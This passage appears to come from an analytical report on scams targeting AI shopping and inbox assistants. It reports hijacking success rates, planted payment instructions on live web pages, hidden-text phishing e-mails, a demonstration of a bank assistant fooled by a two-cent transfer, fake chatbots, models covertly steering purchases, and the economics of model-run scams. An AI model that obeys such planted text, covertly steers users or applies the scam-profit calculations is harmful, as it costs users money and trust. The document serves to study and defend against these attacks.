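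With the warning, the three models completed 154 of 159 tasks on legitimate sites, a drop of 3 percentage points. If one shopping trip in a thousand reaches a scam site, then over 10,000 trips the warning would prevent two or three fraudulent payments and interrupt about 300 honest purchases. The estimate of 300 is very rough because it rests on five failures, and users can finish an interrupted purchase by hand. Still, the interruptions give a company that sells convenience a reason to hesitate before adding the one-sentence warning.

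The assistants also did very little checking of their own. They visited an "About", terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of the 492 runs in which they were deceived. In a further 100 runs, two of the models were allowed to consult other websites but never did.

### From rebuilt sites to real shops

Nobody, including Wu and colleagues, has given the same sites and requests to human shoppers, so the 22% doesn't show that assistants are more gullible than people, or whether a deceived assistant raises or lowers q. The 2008 spam study doesn't provide a human baseline either, because the visitors to its pharmacy site were browsing an unsolicited offer, whereas the assistants had been told to complete the transaction. A fairer comparison would be with shoppers who already have the coat in their basket.

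The study also can't measure how often a shopping trip ends in fraud, because every run begins with the assistant already on the site. An assistant could reach a scam site through an ordinary search. Wu and colleagues document a 2026 case in which a fake shop using the name of the supermarket ALDI held the top sponsored place in Google's results for a television on wheels. Browser warnings would catch only some of these sites. According to research the paper cites, Google's Safe Browsing service flags fewer than one in five phishing sites, and takes an average of four and a half days to do so.

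The rebuilt sites always displayed a sign of the fraud before the final step. About half of the originals had at least part of that sign, and the researchers added it to the rest. This made the test fair, since an assistant can't detect what no page reveals, but the coat seller has no reason to show such a sign. A shop that looks normal until the coat fails to arrive might deceive assistants more often than the table suggests. On the other hand, in almost half of the runs where the assistant warned its user, it had stopped before the decisive evidence came on screen. It was reacting to something else about the site, which a real scam shop might also have.

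Deception rates varied widely between sites. Of the 363 sites, 186 deceived none of the six models and 13 deceived all of them. The fifth that deceived the most models accounted for 67% of the deceived runs, which implies a deception rate of around 73% on those sites. Each model tried each task only once, so luck put some of the sites in that group. Still, two features stood out in the researchers' analysis. A request for money raised the odds of deception about tenfold, and a plausible web address under the site's own brand more than doubled them. A site for an invented coat brand, whose address can match its name, should therefore deceive assistants more often than a fake ALDI site.

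Scammers copy whatever works, and they can test a fake shop on the same assistants that the public uses. If they keep only the templates that fool assistants, the rate for the hardest fifth may be a better guide than the average. Model makers can respond too, and the effect of the one-sentence warning suggests that they have plenty of room to make assistants more resistant.

### How often hijacking works

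Hijacking tests count how often planted text gets an assistant to do what the attacker wants. The attacker often has several attempts and needs only one success, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. Many companies run safeguards alongside the model, such as filters that look for planted instructions, and test the assistant with and without them.

The figures below are for versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus model. They come from Anthropic, VentureBeat and The Decoder, including The Decoder's earlier article *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The security firm Gray Swan designed some of the tests.

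| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's browser extension | 100 per environment | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with improved ones |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
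| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | | 0% |

The clearest improvement is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which were given the same test. The older Gray Swan figures may come from a different test. Results also depend on the setting. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded most of the time on a graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment.

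No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which is an excellent result but doesn't mean the risk is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%. Real attackers will also look for attacks that the testers didn't think of. Opus 5 dates from July, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models in November. The risk may be quite different for people who use other companies' assistants. When Opus 4.5 was new, attacks on some rival models had success rates as high as 92% on Gray Swan's test.

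The single-attempt rate is closer to q, because a planted page usually gets one chance with each assistant that reads it. The many-attempt rate is closer to the chance that a persistent attacker finds any text that works. The attacker can then use that text on everyone with the same assistant. Guardio argued that scammers would need to break only one model, because a million users may rely on copies of it, whereas human victims differ from one another. Hijacking is therefore likely to yield almost nothing for months and then a great deal until the model's maker notices.

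Attempts also aren't independent. If each of 100 attempts on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, which means that nearly all attempts failed in some scenarios, while in others they succeeded fairly easily.

Most instructions planted on real web pages are much weaker than those professional testers write. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested 13 models by having them summarise real pages that contained planted instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate dropped to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

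These results suggest that a scammer targeting today's assistants would do better with an ordinary-looking fake shop than with planted instructions. The comparison is loose, because Wu and colleagues tested different models from those in the hijacking table. But the gap is wide, and a fake shop also works on people.

### Planted payment instructions on the live web

Google searched for instructions aimed at AI systems in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Most of those it found were harmless or merely pushy, such as pranks, requests for AI systems to go away, and instructions to recommend the site owner's business. The malicious ones were meant to make AI systems steal data or delete files, and most looked like experiments by individuals. The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026,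 but Google gave no absolute counts. Google did not list payment fraud as a category.

Khodayari and colleagues did publish counts. In about half of the October 2025 snapshot, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Two more sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The largest group was meant to make AI systems produce nonsense. Another 1,040 promoted a product or content, and 13 were meant to obtain secrets. The researchers had no category for payments either.

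Both teams began by searching for stock phrases, such as those telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. A scammer can write that a fee is due without using such a phrase, so these searches could easily miss the planted text that suits scammers best. The searches also covered little of social media, where many scams start.

Security companies searching for malicious pages found attempts to obtain payments. In March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, described 12 live cases, four of them attempts to obtain money. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, listed ten cases, two of them about money. By July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* had described another campaign, built on very small payments.

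| Payment sought | Reported by |
|---|---|
| Subscription to a "pro" plan | Unit 42 |
| Donation through a payment link | Unit 42 |
| Donation through a payment link, on another site | Sewani |
| $5,000 by PayPal | Unit 42 and Sewani |
| $45 for running shoes | Unit 42, with the same site on Zscaler's list |
| $3 for a software licence | Zscaler |

The three reports contain seven payment cases, but two are the same PayPal site. Zscaler also linked the shoe site to the operator behind the $3 licence. That leaves about five separate operators, and some may not be serious. Sewani takes the exact sum and detailed steps in the PayPal case as evidence that its author meant it for immediate use. But a prankster could have written the same thing, and a scammer who hoped to go unnoticed would be unlikely to ask for $5,000 at once.

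The ten linked software repositories that Zscaler traced to one operator are better evidence of organisation than the reuse of the same wording on many sites, which Sewani also cites as a sign of organised tools. That sign is doubtful because the web-wide counts show that reuse is just as common among the jokes. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the instructions, and the most common one was a request for random numbers.

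That operator's main site was designed to look like software documentation. An assistant helping a programmer would find it through a search, read that an error could be fixed only with a $3 licence, and be directed to a payment page. Like the fake CAPTCHA, this attack has features of both hijacking and deception. The page contained instructions hidden from human readers, but the lie made payment seem necessary for the programmer's own task, and human visitors saw the same demand for payment.

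Zscaler tried the site on 26 models in a simulated environment. Four of them (15%) paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test gave the assistants a payment tool, no spending limit and instructions to work independently, so conditions were close to the worst case. Some of the four models were already old by the summer of 2026. The 15% does not measure the share of users whose assistant would pay, since one popular assistant could have more users than the other 25 together.

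A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing assistants to treat it as the official one. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake under some conditions, but none did when they could also see the real site. Comparing a site with a known original therefore seems to be a good defence, but the assistants in *ScamWorld* that could have looked elsewhere never did.

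A $3 charge looks like a poor return for the effort. The operator needs 334 payments to collect $1,000. If 2% of visiting assistants paid, that would take nearly 17,000 visits from assistants that can spend money and are looking for one obscure piece of software. But a charge this small could fall under a spending limit that would block the $45 shoe purchase, and few people would bother to dispute it, so the operator would keep almost all of each payment. Ten such sites cost little more than one, and the approach would make more sense if many more assistants could pay without asking.

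Unit 42 also found a scam page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount, with hidden instructions for AI systems that review advertisements to approve it. The scammer was trying to manipulate the advertising platform's assistant to reach human buyers. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked on a review system in actual use.

### Attempts and confirmed losses

None of these reports on the live web identifies a consumer who lost money because of a hijacked assistant. They document planted instructions and, in Zscaler's case, a simulation in which some models obeyed them. The closest evidence of a loss is that the cryptocurrency address on the $3 site had received payments, but these were for larger amounts, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right amount would be weak evidence that an assistant had sent it, because the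 site asked human programmers for the same fee.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, goes further and says that the two campaigns caused financial losses. An AI system generated the entry's summary, and Zscaler's own report doesn't support the claim.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that hijacking has cost consumers nothing. Someone who finds a $45 charge for running shoes on a statement would probably report a stolen card, and the bank would have little reason to ask whether an assistant had placed the order. Losses to deceived assistants would be even harder to spot. A user who asks an assistant for a coat, pays for it and never receives it has the same complaint as someone who ordered from a fake shop without an assistant.

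## Assistants that pass scams on to their users

Some assistants can complete a purchase on their own, but many people still read an assistant's answer and make the payment themselves. A scammer can reach those people by getting a false phone number, a fake shop or a phishing message into the answer.

In the campaign equation, an assistant that passes on a scam can raise a, the share of people who respond. People who ask for a shop or a support line already intend to use one, unlike most people who get a cold call. The assistant can also raise q, the share of responders who pay, because the scammer no longer looks like a stranger contacting them unprompted and the assistant appears to have done some checking. The Chicago experiment is slight evidence for this, since the few people who rang the fake agency themselves went along with it more often than those who answered its calls.

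In exchange, the scammer gives up control of N, because only people who happen to ask the right question will see the false answer. More than half of British adults now search the web with AI, according to a Which? survey of 4,189 people reported in Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, but few of them need a cruise line's phone number on any given day.

### False numbers and false references

One of those few was a Royal Caribbean customer in 2025. He couldn't find a phone number in the company's app, so he searched Google. Its AI Overview, the summary that Google places above ordinary results, gave him an impostor's number. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187* records that he handed over his credit card details and later found $768 in fraudulent charges.

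ChatGPT gave out the same number. OpenAI replied, in a Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that many of the web pages ChatGPT had cited for the number seemed to have disappeared since. The scammers had apparently deceived the assistants without hijacking them, by putting their number next to the company's name on ordinary web pages for the assistants to find.

The problem continued for at least another year. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes chatbots and AI search sending people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reports that travellers lost thousands of dollars this way. Fake support numbers appeared in search results long before AI summaries did. But AI summaries tend to state one number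 confidently instead of listing several sources, so callers probably compare less. Individual cases can't show whether AI search produces more victims than the search it replaced.

A false answer can also help a scammer whose target has already responded. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports FBI allegations that an Oregon man posed as an NFL player and, with a partner, took $1.3 million from dozens of women. AI Overviews supported the false identity. If there were 50 women, their average loss was $26,000, more than thirty times the cruise customer's loss.

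Herley noted that people who look up a scammer's story tend to drop out, but a false confirmation from an assistant gives them a reason to stay. The confirmation also comes late, when a romance scammer may have spent weeks on the conversation, so even a small rise in q at that stage is worth a lot.

### Fake shops in shopping answers

Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, has the best count of bad recommendations. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about where to buy 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a risky site appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall.

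Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that 57% of the answers that included a risky site recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment, and 9% warned the shopper away. By that breakdown, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site and fewer than 1% warned against one.

That 5% is not the chance that a shopper loses money. Podqi counted shops that impersonate a brand as risky, but also sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses, which can become dangerous if a scammer buys them. Podqi also wrote the questions itself. Those about international delivery and regional websites produced risky addresses 16% of the time, partly because the assistants invented regional shops for brands that have none. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, so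 it may already be out of date. As Antipov points out, the study has no data on how many people follow such links or lose money.

Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that more than 18% of answers in Podqi's study "drew on" a fake, infringing or invalid website. The article relays CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*, which warned Black Friday shoppers in November that AI agents often can't tell copies from real stores. The difference between the two figures is unexplained. The higher one may include sites that an assistant consulted but never showed to the user, so the lower one is the safer guide to what shoppers see.

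The same article reports that when asked where to buy Stüssy clothing, Perplexity named a copycat as the official site and called it the best starting point for "guaranteed authentic items". Shoppers have less reason to discount that claim when it comes from Perplexity than when a fake shop makes it about itself.

Podqi found risky links about half as often for well-known companies as for small ones, presumably because an assistant has seen the real address many times. A test in ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) placed an invented company among five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended it in 94–100% of runs. Only the newest, Claude Fable 5, consistently left it out and explained that it couldn't verify the company. An assistant could avoid most fakes by recommending only famous brands, but honest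 small firms would lose recommendations. In a second study in the article, 85% of AI recommendations went to brands outside their industry's top five.

National Trading Standards in Britain reports in *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* that AI recommendations send "hundreds of visitors per day" to cloned shops that take payment for goods that never arrive. The figure comes from Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, and could refer to each shop or to all of them together.

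If one clone got 300 such visits a day and sold coats for $80, it would receive less than one order a day at the 2008 pharmacy site's rate of one purchase per 376 visits. The rate might be higher here because the visitors had asked for a shop and believed they had found a real one. If 2% of them bought a coat, the clone would receive six orders a day, worth $480, and the scammer would pay nothing for the visits. The 2% is an assumption, and Ask Silver's data don't include sales.

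National Trading Standards attributes the recommendations to "poisoning", in which criminals plant documents in the data that developers use to train a model. Research suggests that a fairly small number of documents can be enough. But an assistant that searches the web can find a cloned shop the same way it finds a real one, with no tampering in training. The appearance of clones in AI search fits either explanation. Live search is the simpler one, and the problem would also be easier to fix, by taking down pages rather than retraining a model.

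The victims may differ from those of telephone scams. Techlicious reports that in a survey by the security company Norton, 46% of Generation Z respondents planned to use ChatGPT for gift ideas, compared with 16% of baby boomers.

### An e-mail written for two readers

Besides deceiving assistants with fake shops and false numbers, scammers can try to hijack one that summarises its user's inbox. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. The e-mail included a password-protected attachment that led to malware or credential theft, and gave the reader the password. It also contained hidden text that could make the assistant's summary present the e-mail as legitimate or urgent.

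People overlook most ordinary phishing e-mails, and this attack aims to get them noticed. If the summary lists the message among three things to deal with today, more recipients will open it, which raises a. The effect on q is probably smaller, because recipients who open the message see the original e-mail and can judge it without the assistant.

Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and the account doesn't show that an assistant obeyed the hidden text or that anyone lost money. The technique had circulated for a while. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking e-mails, and an advisory from SmarterMSP covered a similar weakness in Google's Gemini. Another of Barracuda's examples targets companies rather than consumers. It is an invoice with hidden text that instructs the assistant to add a change of payment details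 to the recipient's to-do list.

Adding hidden instructions to an email costs a scammer almost nothing, so even a low success rate would justify it. The main drawback is that the instructions give mail filters one more thing to detect.

### Two cents and a bank's own assistant

A more convincing message could come from inside the victim's bank. The Dutch online bank bunq, which has more than 20 million customers, offers an assistant in its app that answers questions about a customer's account. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe testing it for the security firm Blue41. They sent a customer account €0.02 with planted text in the payment description. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, it read the description and showed what looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

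This attack lacks several of the usual warning signs of phishing because the message appears in the genuine app, in reply to the customer's own question, and can mention real payments. bunq's filters caught a crude version with high confidence but missed one written to resemble an ordinary payment reference. The attack was a controlled demonstration, and Blue41 confirmed that the bank's later changes fixed the problem.

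At roughly two US cents per transfer, c would be about twenty times the tenth of a cent in the invented campaign. If each responder is worth $20 after the cost of conversation, as in that campaign, the scammer needs about one recipient in a thousand to respond to cover the cost of the transfers. That might be easy among customers who see the message, but most won't see it because they won't ask the assistant about their payments while the transfer is still recent.

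The larger obstacles are practical. The sender needs each target's account details and a bank account to pay from, and thousands of two-cent transfers from one account would look odd to the bank. The method therefore suits a scammer with a short list of wealthy targets better than one with a million addresses. A company whose assistant reads customer messages or uploaded documents may be easier to attack, because the scammer can send those without a bank account.

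### Fake assistants

Instead of manipulating someone else's assistant, a scammer can supply one. *Scammers use fake “Gemini” AI chatbot to sell fake “Google Coin”* (Dasic, 2026) describes a chatbot that posed as Google's Gemini, a trusted name, and promised a sevenfold return on a cryptocurrency that Google has never issued. Unlike the giveaway sites that made similar promises a few years ago, it could answer a hesitant visitor's questions, at a cost of perhaps a cent or two per visitor.

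The chatbot had to attract visitors to its own site, but a fake assistant that people install as an app or browser extension would have more time to deceive them. If users grant the necessary permissions, an extension could read the pages they open, learn when they are about to buy something, and suggest a different shop. An add-on to a genuine assistant could do much the same under the genuine product's name. A model's resistance to planted instructions offers no protection against these malicious assistants, because the scammer writes the instructions they are supposed to follow.

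A malicious chatbot would be useful to a scammer even if it never asked for money. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan and Such (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 502 people used chatbots, some of them instructed to draw out personal details. The malicious chatbots extracted significantly more personal information than the harmless ones. The most effective strategies drew on people's tendency to disclose more within what feels like a relationship, while keeping users' sense of risk low. The trial measured only disclosure, though, and a scammer would still have to use details such as a name, an employer and a worry about debt to obtain a payment.

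### How far people follow a steered assistant

Better evidence on buying comes from a trial of covert advertising, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In the trial, 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chat with one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so uninfluenced readers would choose a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

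| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

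Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy, and most people noticed none. Only 22.3% of people reported any steering when the model pushed them openly, and 14.6% did when it concealed the steering.

The model's arguments influenced choices far more than position in the list did. If fake shops work the same way, a shop gains much more when the assistant recommends it than when it merely appears in an answer, and the 57% of Podqi's risky answers that made a recommendation matter more than the 34% that mentioned a shop without comment. The most persuasive model was not the hardest to notice, and it was about 20 percentage points less persuasive when it hid its intent.

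The experiment makes steering look easier than it would be in a fraud. Few people had a reason to resist, because the books were real, participants paid nothing for them, and a random book may suit a reader as well as any other. When Salvi and colleagues offered $1 in place of the book, more than 60% of participants took the dollar, so the choice didn't mean much to most of them. The results apply best to shoppers who have already decided to buy something, such as a coat, and may be almost as indifferent about which of two similar shops sells it.

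*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), a field experiment with 3,160 people, found a much weaker effect in everyday chatbot use. For eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation.

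The covert chatbot had to wait for an opening, and most conversations presumably offered none. A fake assistant built to sell Google Coin has the same problem when a user asks for recipes. A shopping assistant doesn't, because its user brings up the purchase. The small average effect is also less reassuring for fraud than for politics. Moving an election requires changing many minds slightly, but a scammer can profit even if only one user in a thousand pays.

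### Assistants as scam advisers

Assistants also help people avoid scams. Someone who receives a strange message at midnight can paste it into a chatbot and get an opinion in seconds, without the embarrassment of asking a relative. National Trading Standards recommends AI checkers for this purpose, including Ask Silver's. Checkers can also help uncover scams, as when Ask Silver discovered the cloned shops through its users' queries.

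How well an assistant protects users from scam sites depends heavily on whether they ask about them. The models in Wu and colleagues' study recognised nearly all the scam sites when told to judge them. Podqi asked assistants where to shop, and only 9% of the answers that contained a risky site included a warning against it. ChatGPT did best, with warnings in 24% of its risky answers. The two studies used different models and sites, but the gap is too wide for those differences to fully explain it.

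Asking an AI whether a message is genuine doesn't always work either. In Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit*, a writer followed the usual fraud advice and looked up the address behind an email that claimed to have found malware on a phone. The AI Overview wrongly called it "a legitimate sender address" for Google's own security alerts and advised following them, which was worse than giving no answer. Google's press office later confirmed that the address had nothing to do with the company, but most people can't check with the press office.

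Evidence on whether people heed an assistant's warnings is thinner still. In the book experiment, the rate of choosing sponsored books fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with a warning and prominent labels. That drop could be due to chance, although the data are also consistent with a real fall of around 12 points. A warning that a shop will take the user's money ought to have more effect than the milder warning that a book is an advertisement. But a victim who has spent two months talking to a romance scammer may trust the scammer more than the chatbot.

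False alarms also affect whether people heed warnings. Suppose an assistant catches 97% of real scams and wrongly flags 9% of legitimate sites, the highest false-alarm rate among Wu and colleagues' models. If people ask it only about sites they already suspect, and half of those are scams, about 92% of its warnings will be right. If it checks every shop its user visits, and one in a hundred is a scam, about 10% of its warnings will be right, or one for every nine false alarms. Many users would probably learn to click past them.

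## Estimating the change in cost and reach

Nobody has measured how much fraud manipulated assistants cause, so any estimate has to combine a few measured rates with a larger number of assumptions. When a malicious assistant talks to targets in place of a human worker, only the handling cost in the campaign equation changes. Assistants that make payments for their users need a separate equation, because the scammer's income then depends on how many people let software spend their money.

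### Cheaper conversation in the invented campaign

The invented campaign sent a million messages, got 1,000 responders and made a profit of $14,000. Every input was an assumption, and the table below changes only two of them, h and q. The middle column includes the cost of a senior closer, who takes over from the model for 5% of responders at $200 each.

| Share of responders who pay (q) | Human worker, h = $20 | Model with human closer, h = $10.02 | Model alone, h = $0.02 |
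|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$6,000 | $3,980 | $13,980 |
| 2% | $14,000 | $23,980 | $33,980 |
| 3% | $34,000 | $43,980 | $53,980 |
| Break-even q | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Replacing the worker with a two-cent model saves the scammer almost exactly as much as one extra percentage point of q would bring in. The scammer would therefore be no worse off if the model persuaded only half as many people to pay. If a human closer is still necessary, the scammer has to keep about three-quarters of the payers. This makes the weak evidence on q less of a problem, since nothing in the studies of persuasion suggests that current models are only half as convincing as a worker with a script.

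Cheaper conversation also lowers the smallest theft worth attempting, though by less than the fall in h suggests. At q = 2%, the human-run campaign must take at least $1,300 from each payer to break even, and the model-run one must take $301. Nearly all of the $301 covers messages and fixed costs, which still come to $6 per responder. If the scammer sends ten million messages with the same fixed costs, the minimum falls to $76 with a model and $1,075 with human workers. At that scale, a model-run scam that needs a real conversation can break even on thefts about the size of the $80 coat.

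Thefts smaller than that are profitable only if responders cost almost nothing to attract, as when people answer a marketplace listing. One of the sites that Wu and colleagues rebuilt charged job-seekers $8 to "activate" a work account. If 2% of responders paid, the fee would bring in 16 cents per responder. Five minutes of a worker's time would cost more than that, at 25 cents, but a conversation at the price Squire measured would leave more than 14 cents. The remainder has to pay for everything Squire's experiment left out, including an account that survives content moderation and a way to move the money.

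### The expected take from an assistant's visit

When assistants do the paying, the scammer's expected take is

A × w × s × u × G − D

A is the number of visits assistants make to the scam page, and w is the share of those assistants that can pay. The scam manipulates a share s of the assistants that can pay. The user approves, or never sees, a share u of the resulting payments. G is again what the scammer keeps from each payment, and D is the cost of preparing the scam.

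With w = 5%, s = 28%, u = 20% and G = $50, each visit is worth 14 cents before D. Only the 28% was measured, as the rate at which assistants in Wu and colleagues' tests went ahead with scams that asked for a payment. Those assistants already had an order to buy or book something on the site, so w must cover only assistants that can pay and have come to the page to do so, not every assistant with a saved card. This excludes the many visits in which an assistant is only comparing prices.

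In this example, 0.28% of visits end in a payment the scammer keeps, close to the 0.27% of visitors to the pharmacy site in the 2008 spam study who tried to buy. If each of those buyers paid $50, a human visit would be worth 13 cents.

The pharmacy's visitors had followed a link in spam, though, and people who are looking for a shop are more likely to buy. If 2% of them bought, as assumed earlier for visitors to a cloned shop, a human visit would be worth $1, seven times as much as a visit by an assistant. People sent by an assistant may be worth even more. FashionUnited's *7 in 10 US consumers use AI to shop* reports that visits referred by AI converted 42% better than those from other channels, whereas a year earlier they had converted 38% worse. If the same advantage applied to fake shops, a visitor sent by an assistant would bring the scammer $1.42. On these assumptions, an assistant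 that sends its user to a fake shop is worth about ten times as much per visit as one that might pay by itself.

The difference comes almost entirely from w, the share of visiting assistants that can pay and have come to buy. A visit from one of these assistants is worth $2.80 in the example, because s × u is 5.6%. An average assistant's visit would be worth as much as a motivated human's if w rose from 5% to about 36%.

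### How many purchases assistants make

The first useful data on buying assistants came from the 2026 holiday season. More people are certainly using AI to shop. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to retail sites rose 91% in a year, and Visa Acceptance Solutions' *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index Agentic Edition* (2026) reports that 48% of online shoppers had used AI to research their latest purchase. But Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, notes in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that traffic figures like Adobe's count people who click through from an assistant and then buy for themselves. Assistants themselves place far fewer orders.

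| Source | Share of purchases made by assistants | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Manic | 1 order in 6,150 (0.016%) | Black Friday 2026 |
| Landymore, on Stripe data | About 0.05% of value | Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026 |
| Huxiu | 0.4% of transactions, 0.2% of value | Late 2026 |
| Lichtenberg | Less than 1% | Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026 |

The lowest figure comes from *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from assistants over the weekend. The 0.05% is that sum divided by the $40 billion Stripe processed in total over the same days of 2025, so the true share is probably a little lower. Stripe's figure also covers only assistants that pay through its own systems.

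Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Chinese business article, reports that assistants placed 0.4% of orders and accounted for 0.2% of their value. These shares don't fit its averages of about $217 per assistant order and $98 per ordinary purchase, which would put the assistants' share of value at about 0.9%. The shares and the averages must come from different groups of shops, and the 0.4% is best treated as a generous upper estimate.

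Shopping through AI assistants has grown very fast from almost nothing. Forter counted 197 times as many assistant orders during Cyber Week as in the previous year's peak season, and a 16-fold rise over the 90 days to the end of November. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) cites a hundredfold rise in assistant traffic recorded by Cheq, another security company. If orders kept growing 16-fold every 90 days, assistants would go from one order in 6,150 to a tenth of all orders in about seven months. But that rate may not last, because much of the growth came from a one-time event, Meta's September launch of Muse, an assistant that can shop.

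Ndidi Oteh, head of Accenture's marketing arm, also thinks assistants could make 10% of these purchases next year, according to *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Surveys suggest slower adoption. In an Accenture survey covered by Chain Store Age, 9% of consumers said they would let an assistant shop on its own and complete the purchase. If all of them did so for one purchase in five, assistants would make about 2% of purchases.

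Other surveys mostly give similar answers about payment:

| Survey | Finding |
|---|---|
| Clutch | 4% would let AI complete a purchase |
| CXM's *Consumers Will Let AI Shop for Them, Just Don’t Touch the Card* (2026) | 6% have ordered through an assistant, and 58% are open to it |
| Gartner (2026) | At most 11% would let AI make purchase decisions, even for cheap household goods |
| HomePage News' *Survey Foretells Future of Brands Marketing to AI Agents* (2026) | 38% say they have bought something inside ChatGPT |

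The last result is hard to believe given the others. It comes from Omnisend, which sells marketing software to online shops. Some respondents may have counted purchases they made after clicking a link in ChatGPT. Gartner's figure also has a weakness, because only 322 people took part.

None of these surveys measures w, which concerns visits rather than people. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) finds that shops can't yet match assistants' visits to orders, so w has to be assumed. The 5% in the example falls within the surveys' range. It could be too high, because most visits are probably for research, or too low, because people who let an assistant buy may send it to many more shops.

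How an assistant checks out also affects w. Some assistants buy through a commerce protocol, which gives them a direct route to a shop's checkout but works only with shops that support it. Others use the shop's ordinary pages as a person would, so they can pay a fake shop that doesn't support the protocol. Forter found that orders placed through ordinary pages rose from 15% of assistant orders in early September to 80% in late November. The number of assistants that can pay a fake shop therefore grew even faster than the number that can pay at all.

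### Order sizes and approvals

On Forter's network, 26% of assistant orders were under $50, 46% were between $50 and $200, and 10% were over $500. The average was $218, well above the typical order, because travel bookings average $509. Risky merchants pay fees and have some of their money withheld, so a scammer would at first keep roughly $50 (G in the example) of an $80 sale, and about $130 to $150 of a $218 sale.

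Refunds could lower G further, but they may be harder to get when an assistant has paid. According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, banks regard such a purchase as authorised because the customer gave the assistant permission to act. The article names American Express as the only card provider that covers assistants' mistakes. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports similar warnings from large US banks. But these warnings concern mistaken orders, and a buyer whose coat never arrives can still complain, even if an assistant ordered it.

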